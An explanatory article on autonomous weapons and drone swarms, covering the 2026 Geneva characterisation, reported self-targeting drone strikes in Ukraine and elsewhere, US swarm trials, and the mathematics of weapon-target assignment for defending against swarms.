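# Autonomous weapons and swarm combat: what humans can decide, and what control means when machines learn the tactics

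## What are autonomous weapons and swarms?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. A swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles, in the air, on land or at sea, that coordinate with one another. An autonomous weapon can be a single gun, and a swarm can be unarmed, such as a group of drones mapping a flooded town. Militaries are now testing the two together, in groups of armed vehicles that divide tasks among themselves. Some of the tactics for these groups come from automated search or machine learning rather than military manuals. There is dispute in both engineering and law over what people can still decide about an attack by such a group, and when they have to decide it.

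The main diplomatic forum for that dispute is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 states parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. It has no protocol on autonomous weapons, but the law of armed conflict applies to them as it does to any weapon.

### Identify, select, engage

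Autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots", are usually defined by what they do rather than by their shape. They identify, select and engage targets. Identifying means that the system's software matches something in the sensor data to a target profile, a description that people have stored in it. Selecting means choosing that object to attack, and engaging means applying force. Anews explains in a guide to the debate that the person who switched the weapon on may therefore not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

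The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, dated January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets ...". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes both definitions in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Suppose a defensive missile can steer itself. If an officer picks one incoming aircraft on the radar screen and the missile homes in on it, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the officer tells the system to stop any aircraft of a certain type that enters a zone, and the system finds and attacks one, it is autonomous. The steering may be identical in both cases, so the classification depends on whether the officer or the system picked that particular aircraft.

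Even the word "select" is ambiguous. Sari points out that armed forces choose targets in stages, starting with a large pool of candidates and narrowing it. A weapon in the field typically performs only a late stage, matching what it senses against a profile that people wrote. The machine never selects alone if "select" covers the whole process, but if it covers only the last step, the machine does select alone and the word leaves out most of the human contribution. Sari concludes that a definition should rely less on the verbs and more on how operator and system divide the work. This is a serious objection, because on the broad reading a definition that required selection with no human part in it would cover almost no weapon.

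### The Geneva wording of September 2026

In Geneva, a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) spent three years on elements of a possible agreement. It adopted its final report by consensus at its session of 4 September 2026 (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3; UNODA, 2026). The report is not binding, but paragraph 25 gives a working characterisation of "lethal autonomous weapon systems". In substance, it covers weapons and technical components that together are capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operating the system.

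Hours before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read into the record how the group understood the paragraph. His words come from a United Nations transcript made by speech-recognition software, which has no official standing, so they can help interpret the text but can't replace it. He made two points that matter for everything that relies on the definition.

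One concerns the words "is capable of", which he said govern all that follows. The test is therefore what a system can do, not its designers' purpose or its primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and primary function and had not adopted them. A weapon with a mode for finding targets on its own thus falls within the characterisation even if its makers built it mainly for targets that an operator picks. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon "is intended to" do, so it leaves more room for argument about such a weapon.

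His other point concerns the phrase "specific group of targets". The paragraph's characterisation covers systems for which people set only the characteristics of possible targets, but excludes those for which people have determined the specific target or specific group of targets. Its scope therefore depends on what counts as a specific group. In den Bosch defines this as a grouping, such as a particular formation, that the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have themselves settled on. "Those four drones now approaching from the north" would be a specific group. "Any drone that approaches tonight" would be a category within which the system itself works out which objects to engage, so the characterisation would cover a weapon with that task.

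Several delegations had wanted tighter text. In a debate earlier that week, covered in the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Bangladesh asked for the wording "a group of specific targets" instead. It argued that placing "specific" before "targets" would mean a human must have determined each member of the group and not only its outline. Panama and Colombia also favoured that order, while South Korea thought the extra word redundant. Ireland worried that an exemption with no limit of time or place could let troubling systems through, because an operator's judgement about a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon travels and the farther it goes. Brazil had proposed tying the exemption to the moment and circumstances of the attack. The chair's recorded understanding settles who must choose the group, but it does not mention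 how long before the attack the choice may be made.

States argued longer over the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States among those that insisted on keeping it because it is in the group's mandate. Panama objected that the term has no legal basis in humanitarian law, which protects people from injury as well as death and also protects civilian objects. The compromise keeps the word but adds that using a system without killing anyone does not exclude it from the characterisation. When South Korea proposed adding "with lethal force" to the opening words, New Zealand replied that "lethal" would then have to describe what the weapon could do, regardless of the result of a particular use. In den Bosch probably answered that concern by remarking that "is capable of" also applies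 to "the manner of engagement".

Opinions differ on how much the final night's changes weakened the text. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters, in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, that states had substantially diluted it in the last hours. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts the characterisation among the report's positive elements and criticises cuts elsewhere. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), had called the July draft of the paragraph workable and urged states not to narrow it. Even a broad characterisation does not by itself prohibit the weapons it covers, as France and others had pointed out in 2025. The characterisation can also still change, and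 the experts have a further mandate for 2027 and 2028.

### Autonomy without AI, and AI without autonomy

A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. Some sea mines rest on the seabed and explode when a passing ship's noise or magnetic field crosses a threshold. Nobody approves the explosion, and the trigger can be very simple. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, uses a broad definition that covers any system that applies force in response to sensor input rather than a direct human command. Such a mine fits that definition. It fits the Geneva wording less well because to select, as Sari notes, means to choose among alternatives, and a simple mine hardly does that.

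A ship's close-in defence gun fits both. The American Phalanx has been in service since 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. It uses radar to search for incoming missiles and aircraft, evaluates the threat, tracks it, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. Its design is decades older than today's machine learning. Kayser and Pletsch give three reasons why such guns have caused comparatively little alarm: they stay in one place, their users are beside them and can switch them off, and their target profiles are simple. On the open sea, for example, a fast object heading for a warship is rarely civilian.

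A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses the target and fires, even if its software holds it steady in wind or uses AI to mark moving vehicles on a screen. AI programs that recommend targets to a headquarters are not autonomous weapons either. Sari classes them as decision support because they inform decisions to use force but don't apply it themselves.

AI has no clear boundary. Kayser and Pletsch borrow an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: a thermostat with two rules is plainly not AI, but it is hard to say how many rules would make it AI. AI matters to the debate because it can let a weapon recognise more kinds of things and operate in more places, and can make the weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain.

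### In, on and out of the loop

People describe the human role in an attack in terms of a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop approves each attack. A human on the loop supervises a weapon that acts by itself, and can stop it. When humans are out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an attack once the weapon is active.

A gun that protects a harbour from drones might have two modes. In one, each approaching drone appears on a screen and the gun fires only if an officer presses a button. In the other, the gun fires unless the officer stops it. Switching between them requires only a change of setting. Human control can also weaken without anyone intending it. If jamming cuts the link to a supervised vehicle and the vehicle carries on attacking, its supervisor is out of the loop. Speed can have the same effect, because an officer with only half a second to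 press a stop button is on the loop in name only.

The three labels describe how a weapon is being used at a particular time, whereas the Geneva characterisation describes what the weapon can do. On the chair's reading, the harbour gun would count as an autonomous weapon system even on a day when the officer approves every shot. Even when humans are "out of the loop", someone chose to activate the weapon before the attack and may have set limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements.

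### What makes a group a swarm

Drones form a swarm when each one adjusts its actions to what the others are doing. A hundred drones flown separately by a hundred pilots are not a swarm. The number of drones matters less than this mutual adjustment, and a swarm may be unarmed.

The coordination can be central or distributed. For example, three unarmed patrol boats at the 10, 20 and 90 metre marks of a 100-metre line might need to spread out evenly. Under central coordination, a computer on shore collects their positions, works out that the best places are 25, 50 and 75, and sends each boat there. Under distributed coordination, neither a central computer nor any boat has a plan for the whole group. In each round, every boat moves to the midpoint between its two neighbours, with the outermost boats counting the end of the line as a neighbour. After one round the boats are at 10, 50 and 60.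 After two they are at 25, 35 and 75, and within a few more they settle close to 25, 50 and 75.

The central method reaches the answer in one step, and a person who wants to know what the group will do next can look at the shore computer. But if that computer or its radio fails, the boats have no plan. The distributed method is slower here, but it still works after losses. If one boat is lost, the other two move to about 33 and 67 without new orders. It can also require less communication, since twenty boats in a row need only 19 links between neighbours, compared with 190 if every boat is linked to every other. However, the group's behaviour emerges from many local adjustments and is not written down anywhere, which makes it harder for a supervisor to foresee or correct. Practical designs can combine the two methods, following a central plan and switching to local rules when the link drops.

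Swarms also make it harder to say what counts as one weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December draft, described an autonomous weapon system as a functionally integrated combination of "one or more weapons" and technological components. Under that wording, a vehicle that only carries a camera and another that only carries a munition could form one system. Delegations argued over "functionally integrated" until the last week. For New Zealand, the important point was that the parts work together to produce the three functions.

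### Three duties in any attack

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places duties on states and people, not machines. The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. Precautions in attack require them to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm.

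The definition of "select" matters for target verification. A person who sends a weapon against one chosen object can verify that object beforehand, but if the weapon will later pick an object from a category, there is no specific object to verify yet. According to Sari, the ICRC would have the operator finish verification before launch. Sari argues instead that the duty to verify applies to the actual object, so it cannot end until the system has found that object.

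### Policy, score, training, simulation

In machine learning, a policy is the rule that turns what a system senses into an action. The patrol boats' rule, "Move to the midpoint", is a policy that a person wrote. In a learned system, nobody writes the policy by hand. It is often a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers.

People do write the score, a number that measures how well things went. For the boats, it might be the widest gap on the line with a minus sign, so that it rises from −70 at the start to −25 when they are evenly spread. Training repeatedly adjusts the policy's numbers in whatever direction raises the score. This can take a vast number of attempts, so it usually happens in a simulation, a computer model of the boats and the water in which collisions do no damage. Both the score and the simulation are simplifications. A score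 that measures only gaps leaves out fuel use, and training in a simulated harbour without currents does not prepare the policy to handle them.

Engineers can fix a learned policy's numbers before anyone uses it, so that the system applies the same rule throughout, or they can let the policy keep adjusting in the field. The December 2025 draft in Geneva addressed the second possibility by providing that states should ensure a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

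## How much do weapons already decide on their own?

Most of the artificial intelligence on attack drones in Ukraine takes over only after a pilot has chosen the target. The pilot picks an object on the video feed, and software keeps the drone aimed at it for the "last mile", so the attack can continue even if jamming cuts the radio link. Under the American definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous. In August 2026, The New York Times reported that both Russia and Ukraine had also tested drones whose software chooses the target.

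### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flying towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing three people, among them a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă”* relays the Times report, in which military officials and drone experts say that Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that particular station and that its software picked the exact object to strike once it was close. The target was most likely propane tanks, which the developers had trained the software to recognise. People had therefore made one of the main decisions, although much of the coverage called the drone fully autonomous, as does the headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*.

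The drone missed whatever it had picked, so on this account the software did not select the three people who died. The case is evidence that a machine chose an object to aim at, but we can't tell from it whether a human pilot would have hit the same wall.

The claim that the drones were autonomous is based on wreckage from this attack and others in the city. Ukrainian air defence commanders first suspected it because the drones carried small commercial Nvidia computers and had no antennas. A missing antenna proves little, since a drone without one could be following a preset route. The Times report acknowledges this but argues that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip. However, investigators also found terrain images on the computer, which let the drone follow landmarks and stay on course. Matching images also takes computing power, so the chip could be there just for navigation.

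The code is better evidence. Ukrainian officials say the module was unencrypted and that they could read in it which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack. Times reporters saw the remains of two such drones and photographed the computer, and Nvidia confirmed which model of computer it was, but the account of what the code contains comes only from Ukraine, one side in the war.

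Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told the Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the same drone a pre-programmed tool that had learned in virtual reality to follow certain objects. Both descriptions can be right, because people had chosen the place and the kinds of object to follow, and the software did the last step.

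The exemption for a "specific group of targets" makes it hard to say whether the drone falls within the Geneva characterisation. A government defending such a weapon could argue that the tanks at one named petrol station are a specific group. A critic could answer that the operators chose a station without choosing any particular tanks. The chair's explanation of September 2026 doesn't clearly support either argument.

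The drone was flying with about five others, according to the regional governor and air defence officers, and none of them gave off radio signals. Drones that don't transmit have few ways of adjusting to one another, and nothing in the reported evidence suggests that these formed a swarm.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's recently dismissed defence minister, told the Times that Ukraine had run its own tests of a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea in recent months. He said the drones went after fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians, but the whole account rests on his word.

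### Libya in 2020 and Sweden in 2026

An earlier claim of this kind spread around the world on much thinner evidence. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that drones had pursued retreating forces during fighting the previous year. The panel named the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a loitering munition (a drone that can wait over an area before diving onto a target). It called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon system and wrote that its programming allowed it to attack without a data link to an operator.

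The panel presented no evidence that a Kargu-2 had picked its own target in a particular attack, or that anyone had died in such an attack, but many news outlets reported its account as the first killing by an autonomous robot. The panel's passage describes what the weapon could do, which might be enough to classify it as autonomous under the Geneva test of capability. But it is far weaker evidence of what happened on the road out of Tripoli than the wreckage is of what happened in Zaporizhzhia.

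*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 21 September 2026) reports the most recent test, in which a Swedish drone chose a target and bombed it successfully, but relied on a map that a human had drawn. How much the drone decided depends on what the map contained. If a person outlines an area and the drone looks for a type of vehicle inside it, the software selects the target, and the map is an operating limit, one of the bounds that people set before an attack. If the person marks the vehicle itself, the person selects the target and the drone only has to find its way there.

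### Jamming or speed?

People can lose their say in a weapon's final choice because an enemy cuts their link to it or because events move faster than they can decide. For Ukraine's attack drones, the evidence favours the first explanation. La Tercera's *Guerra autónoma* quotes a March 2026 Foreign Affairs article in which the former CIA director David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan argue that electronic warfare and air defences are so widespread that no commander can count on continuous human control, and that this has driven both sides towards autonomy. The British Army's *Strength in swarms*, which describes a three-nation trial near Copehill Down, also presents AI-powered swarms as a way around the blocking of signals between drones and pilots.

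The Zaporizhzhia strike fits this explanation. A petrol station stays where it is, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing a tank in a split second. The drones that defend the same city against incoming drones do work against the clock, and people still pilot them for now, according to Antena 3. If speed were the main pressure, one would expect self-targeting to turn up there first. (At sea it did: guns like the Phalanx have had to deal with fast missiles for decades.)

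Jamming only partly explains why weapons decide things on their own, though, because it causes two problems, and neither requires a weapon to choose its own target. One is the loss of satellite navigation. Russia's V2U drone compares camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, which Ukrainian intelligence attributes to the disruption of satellite signals, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. A drone that navigates this way can still leave the choice of target to a person. The other problem is the loss of the pilot's link. Last-mile guidance and fibre-optic cables both address this while leaving the choice with a person. The cable trails behind the drone and carries the pilot's commands, which radio jamming can't block.

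So jamming explains well why some drones navigate and finish an attack alone, but less well why some select targets. Other motives help explain target selection. Drone pilots in Ukraine have become prime targets, and using a weapon that needs no pilot avoids that risk. A drone that recognises objects can also strike more accurately than one flying to preset coordinates. The evidence for all these motives is statements by officers, officials and analysts, which can't be used to measure one motive against another. But they support the narrower claim that jamming has mattered more than speed for attack drones in this war.

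### One operator and several drones

American tests have concentrated instead on the ability of one person to direct a group of drones. On 8 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, troops launched four small drones, some carrying explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks. According to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026), one acted as a "leader" and guided the other three to their targets. An unnamed defence official told the outlet that a single operator had commanded the drones through a shared communication system and that the strikes were nearly simultaneous.

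The software company Auterion gives a slightly different account. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026) reports the company's statement that three armed drones hit three separate targets on 13 January, and its claim to a "global first" for lethal operations of this kind. The fourth drone, missing from this account, may be the leader, but the five-day difference in dates is harder to explain.

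In February the Polish technology site Chip.pl described the operator as a mission commander who gave general orders instead of steering. Auterion's software runs on every drone, and the drones exchange information and organise the attack according to set priorities. When DefenseScoop asked whether and how the drones had used AI, the official did not specify. The public accounts therefore support coordinated movement and timing, but they don't show that software found the tanks on its own. According to Chip.pl, each drone would also carry on with its task if it lost all contact with the operator. That would be useful under jamming, but the operator could not intervene while contact was lost.

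The test was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project to get swarms into military units quickly. The Pentagon wrote in its call for proposals that the United States "lacks the inventory and the doctrine" for massed, coordinated, low-cost robotic systems. Companies had to bring at least four drones working at the same time to a trial in June (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’*, 2026), a small number compared with the hundreds or thousands people talk about. The Pentagon chose 25 companies from a record 133 submissions to demonstrate or observe there (Jamison, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, 2026).

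The project's demands on autonomy were more ambitious. The Pentagon wanted "minimal operator intervention" together with "meaningful human command", and software that could adjust its confidence thresholds and target classes during a mission. A confidence threshold is how sure the software must be before it treats an object as a match. If people set it at 95 per cent before launch and the system lowers it to 80 on the way, more objects count as targets without anyone having approved the change. The Geneva draft of December 2025 would have had states prevent systems from making significant changes of this sort without human intervention. Whether that would cover the adjustments the Pentagon wanted depends on how far the software may move the threshold and who has to agree.

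A second programme, announced in the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch commands into instructions for many kinds of vehicle. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then head of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted people to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language. He called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why. In the same statement he asked for greater "speed and tempo", so speed is part of the American case for autonomy, even if it explains little about Zaporizhzhia.

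The contest's later phases include finding and engaging targets, as The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports. Several defence officials were uneasy about this and wanted generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, to translate commands without controlling how the drones behave. OpenAI's role appears to be limited to translation. Its open-source model would turn voice commands into digital instructions and have no targeting authority, according to unnamed people cited in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026). But if a commander says "stop anything that crosses the river" and the software has to decide what "anything" covers, the software is doing some of the target selection. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators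 have been testing the entries live and that the Pentagon plans to publish results once the contest ends.

Companies report more than the government has confirmed. Swarm Aero (2026) says that one operator used its software at a US Navy experiment in Key West to run seven kinds of platform through a sequence from detecting a target to assessing the damage. It reports three hits from three live shots and calls the sequence autonomous, but does not say whether the operator approved each shot. In film from another company, Scout AI, a person issues orders, the system confirms them, and drones then search for a target and share sensor data. According to the trade outlet NextGen Defense, one drone then strikes while a second watches. These are sales demonstrations, and they omit the information a buyer or a lawyer would most want, such as how often the system picks the wrong object. The US Air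 Force was more explicit about the human role when an uncrewed jet fired a missile at a digital target. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* stresses that humans kept oversight of weapon release.

### Swarms in combat, and in China

Reports of swarms in combat are few and mostly concern small groups. Israel reportedly used one in Gaza in 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that three Ukrainian drones had flown to a Russian position that people had chosen and worked out among themselves exactly when to strike. A much larger Ukrainian operation near Kharkiv in December 2024 used only uncrewed ground and air vehicles, but La Tercera describes the ground vehicles as remotely controlled, so size alone does not make it a swarm. According to TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled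 AI drones*, swarming is not yet a dependable battlefield capability, in part because drones under jamming struggle to share enough data to cooperate.

Most public information about Chinese military swarms comes from state media and manufacturers. The state-owned electronics group CETC announced a flight of 119 small fixed-wing drones in 2017, and in 2020 it released footage of drones launching from tubes on a truck. This material is evidence of mass launch and formation flying, but it doesn't show who or what would pick the targets. The better-documented Chinese work is civilian. In 2022, researchers at Zhejiang University published a study in Science Robotics of ten unarmed, palm-sized drones that flew through a bamboo forest, each planning its own path with its onboard computer.

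### Flying together, attacking together, choosing targets

The phrase "autonomous swarm" covers several abilities that engineers can build separately. In coordinated flight, drones adjust their movements to one another. In a coordinated attack, they also divide up targets or time their strikes. In autonomous target selection, software picks the target, which is possible even with a single drone. The drones in big aerial light shows don't adjust to one another at all, because they follow routes that people programmed in advance.

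| Case | Coordinated flight | Coordinated attack | Software picked the target | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, at a station people chose | Ukrainian officials and experts, via Antena 3 |
| Swedish test, September 2026 | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, with a human-drawn map | Amir |
| Camp Blanding, January 2026 | Yes | Yes, on inflatable tanks | Not shown | US official, via DefenseScoop; Auterion |
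| Ukrainian trio, reported 2025 | Yes | Yes | No, people chose the position | The Wall Street Journal |
| Scout AI film | Yes | One drone struck, one watched | Apparently, after a human order | The company, via NextGen Defense |

Drones have both flown and attacked in coordination in Florida and, reportedly, in Ukraine, where people chose the target. In the best-supported combat case of autonomous target selection, the drones showed no sign of cooperating. Scout AI's film comes closest to showing coordinated flight, coordinated attack and autonomous target selection together, but the company staged it and only one of the drones attacks. Swarm Forge asked for all three abilities in a group of at least four drones, from different makers, that could find and strike a target from start to finish with little help from an operator.

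## Why can no person compute the best tactics against a swarm?

When several drones approach a power station at once, its defenders have to decide which interceptor to send against which drone. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning, have studied this choice since the 1950s. They call it weapon-target assignment, and the goal is to minimize the expected damage. Tactics include much more, such as where to wait and when to fire, but assignment has a precise formula, so we can say fairly exactly what an unaided person can't work out, what a computer can, and what neither can.

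### The formula and a small example

Number the interceptors i and the threats j. The defender looks for the assignment that makes this total as small as possible:

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vⱼ is the damage that threat j will do if nobody stops it, on whatever scale the defender chooses. The probability that interceptor i stops threat j is pᵢⱼ, so 1 − pᵢⱼ is the chance that the threat survives that shot. The exponent xᵢⱼ is 1 if the defender sends interceptor i to threat j and 0 if not. Any number to the power 0 is 1, so interceptors sent elsewhere don't change threat j's chance of survival. Π means "multiply over all interceptors" and Σ means "add over all threats". Each interceptor works only once, so for each i at most one of the xᵢⱼ can be 1. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) applies the same formula to defending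 power plants and similar sites against attack from the air.

Multiplying the chances that each shot misses assumes that the shots succeed or fail independently. If two interceptors each miss half the time, the formula gives the threat a 25 per cent chance of surviving both. If fog blinds both interceptors, the true figure is closer to 50 per cent.

Suppose a drone from the north would do 10 units of damage and a drone from the south would do 8. Interceptor A stops the northern drone with probability 0.9 and the southern drone with probability 0.8. For interceptor B, those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1. Each interceptor can be assigned to either drone, so there are four possible assignments.

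| Plan | Damage prevented, on average | Damage that gets through, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A north, B south | 9.8 | 8.2 |
| A and B both north | 9.8 | 8.2 |
| A and B both south | 6.56 | 11.44 |
| A south, B north | 14.4 | 3.6 |

Sending A south and B north prevents 6.4 + 8 = 14.4 units of expected damage. The obvious approach, taking the best single shot first, prevents only 9.8. It starts by sending A against the northern drone, which prevents 0.9 × 10 = 9 units. B can then add only 0.8, whether it goes south (0.1 × 8) or joins A in the north, where just one unit of expected damage is left to prevent. This approach does worse because it uses A, the better interceptor against both drones, on the only drone B is useful against.

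### Counting the plans

If n different interceptors face n threats and each interceptor can go to any threat, there are nⁿ possible plans. Two against two gives four plans, which anyone can compare by hand. Ten against ten gives 10¹⁰, or ten billion. A computer that checks a billion plans a second needs ten seconds, and a person who checks one a second needs more than 300 years. Twenty against twenty gives about 10²⁶ plans, which would take the same computer about 3.3 billion years.

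The best plan can be found without checking every plan, so these large numbers don't by themselves make the problem hard. If the rules allow exactly one interceptor per threat, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to assign twenty interceptors to twenty threats, and checking them all at a billion a second would take 77 years. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025) explains that the Hungarian method finds the best assignment in a number of steps that grows only with n³, where n is the number of threats. Doubling the size of the attack therefore makes the calculation about eight times as long, which is still very little work for a laptop.

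The general problem is harder because shots at the same threat affect one another's value. B's shot at the northern drone prevents 8 units of damage if only B fires at it, and 0.8 if A does too. So nobody can give each pairing a fixed score and look for the set with the highest total. Norkin shows that when every threat receives exactly one shot, the products in the formula disappear, leaving an ordinary sum that standard methods handle easily.

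### Hard in the worst case

Stuart Lloyd and Hans Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that weapon-target assignment is NP-complete. Their proof concerns the problem of deciding whether any plan can keep the damage within a given limit. Checking a proposed plan takes only a few multiplications, but finding one may take far longer. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose answers are easy to check, in the sense that a fast general method for any one of them would yield fast methods for all the others. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³, rather than exponentially, like 2ⁿ. Nobody has found such a method in half a century, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it.

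The result is about the worst case. It can't be used to predict how long a computer would need for a particular attack by twenty drones, and there could still be a method that solves nearly every case quickly and is very slow on only a few. The problem is NP-complete for both people and machines, but computers do arithmetic faster and can run search methods that no one could carry out in their head.

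Before *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2003; published in Operations Research in 2007), no exact method could solve even 20 interceptors against 20 threats. The paper used a technique called branch and bound. The program fixes one decision, such as sending A north, and calculates an upper limit on what any plan with that decision could achieve. If the limit is lower than the result of a plan it has already found, it discards every plan that includes the decision. In the example, no plan that sends A north can prevent more than 9.8, so a program that has already found a plan that prevents 14.4 can discard them all. With 20 interceptors and 20 threats, one such step at the start removes a twentieth of all plans, about 5 × 10²⁴.

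They also tested a quicker method that doesn't guarantee the best plan. It builds a good plan and then looks for profitable exchanges, in which one interceptor takes over another's threat, that one takes over a third's, and so on. (In the example, a single swap between A and B turns 9.8 into 14.4.) On an ordinary desktop computer of the time, the results were these:

| Interceptors | Threats | Fastest exact method | Quick method |
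|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.94 seconds | under 0.001 seconds |
| 40 | 40 | 51 seconds | 0.015 seconds |
| 80 | 40 | 12 hours | 0.11 seconds |
| 80 | 80 | 16 hours | 0.16 seconds |
| 80 | 160 | 0.06 seconds | 0.22 seconds |
| 200 | 200 | no time given | 1.1 seconds |

In all of these cases the quick method came within a thousandth of one per cent of the optimum. A bigger swarm can make the exact optimum faster to compute, even though the defender fares worse against it. With 80 interceptors, the exact calculation took twelve hours against 40 threats but a fraction of a second against 160. This is probably because a defender outnumbered two to one rarely sends two interceptors at the same threat, so the problem is almost the easy one-to-one version.

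The researchers called the problem "well-solved", but they tested it on randomly generated cases because real data are secret. In those cases, every interceptor had between a 60 and a 90 per cent chance of stopping every threat, so no interceptor's chances varied as much between threats as B's. An attack that is awkward, by chance or by design, could take longer to solve.

A newer solver, described by Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, treats each possible group of interceptors for a threat as a single option. There are far too many groups to list, so the program starts with a few and adds others only when they could improve the plan. Bertsimas and Paskov report that the method scales to 10,000 interceptors and 10,000 threats on a laptop, and that it solves exactly, in seconds, problems that used to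 take hours. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) still describes exact methods as impractical for large real-world allocations with several objectives. That may be true of more complicated versions of the problem, but it is out of date as a general claim about the static version, in which the defender knows every threat and fires all shots at once.

### What the simple rule guarantees

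The obvious approach from the example, always taking the shot that adds most to the plan so far, is what computer scientists call a greedy method. For twenty against twenty, it takes at most 4,200 comparisons. A person making one comparison a second would need up to 70 minutes, while a computer would finish almost instantly.

A theorem from 1978 guarantees that the greedy plan prevents at least half as much damage as the best plan, provided that each interceptor can be used only once and that each further shot at a threat adds less value than the one before. *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021) describes these diminishing returns for this same problem. In the example, the best plan prevents 14.4 in damage, so the theorem guarantees at least 7.2, and the greedy plan prevented 9.8. *Submodular Maximization Under A Matroid Constraint* (2018) reviews such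 guarantees and reports that greedy methods usually do far better than guaranteed and sometimes come close to the optimum.

The guarantee can't be much improved, though. In one example, the northern drone is worth 10 and the southern one 9.9. A never misses either, while B stops the northern drone 99 times in 100 but can't reach the southern one. The greedy method sends A north, which leaves B with nothing useful to do, and prevents 10. Sending A south and B north would prevent 19.8 on average.

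The guarantee also applies to damage prevented, not damage suffered, and the difference matters to people on the ground. If the best plan would stop 99 of 100 units of damage, a greedy plan that stops only 49.5 still satisfies the theorem, but it lets through 50.5 units instead of one.

The greedy method always finds the best plan when all interceptors are identical, meaning that each has the same chance of hitting a given drone, although some drones may be harder to hit than others. If three interceptors each have an even chance against either of the original two drones, successive shots at the northern drone prevent 5, then 2.5, then 1.25 units of damage, and successive shots at the southern one prevent 4, then 2, then 1. The best plan takes the three largest numbers, 5, 4 and 2.5, and any interceptor can take any of the three shots. The mistake in the first example can't happen because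 no interceptor is better suited than another to a particular drone. A battery that fires one kind of interceptor under similar conditions comes close to this case, and a person with a short printed table could handle a small attack well.

### What the static problem leaves out

So far we have assumed that the defender knows how many threats there are, what each would do and how likely each shot is to succeed. Real defenders know less, and they often have more than one chance to shoot. Operations researchers call the problem dynamic weapon-target assignment when the defender fires, looks at the result and decides again. *Efficient Decision Makings for Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2010) defines the aim as preserving as much of the total value of the defended assets as possible through all stages of the defence.

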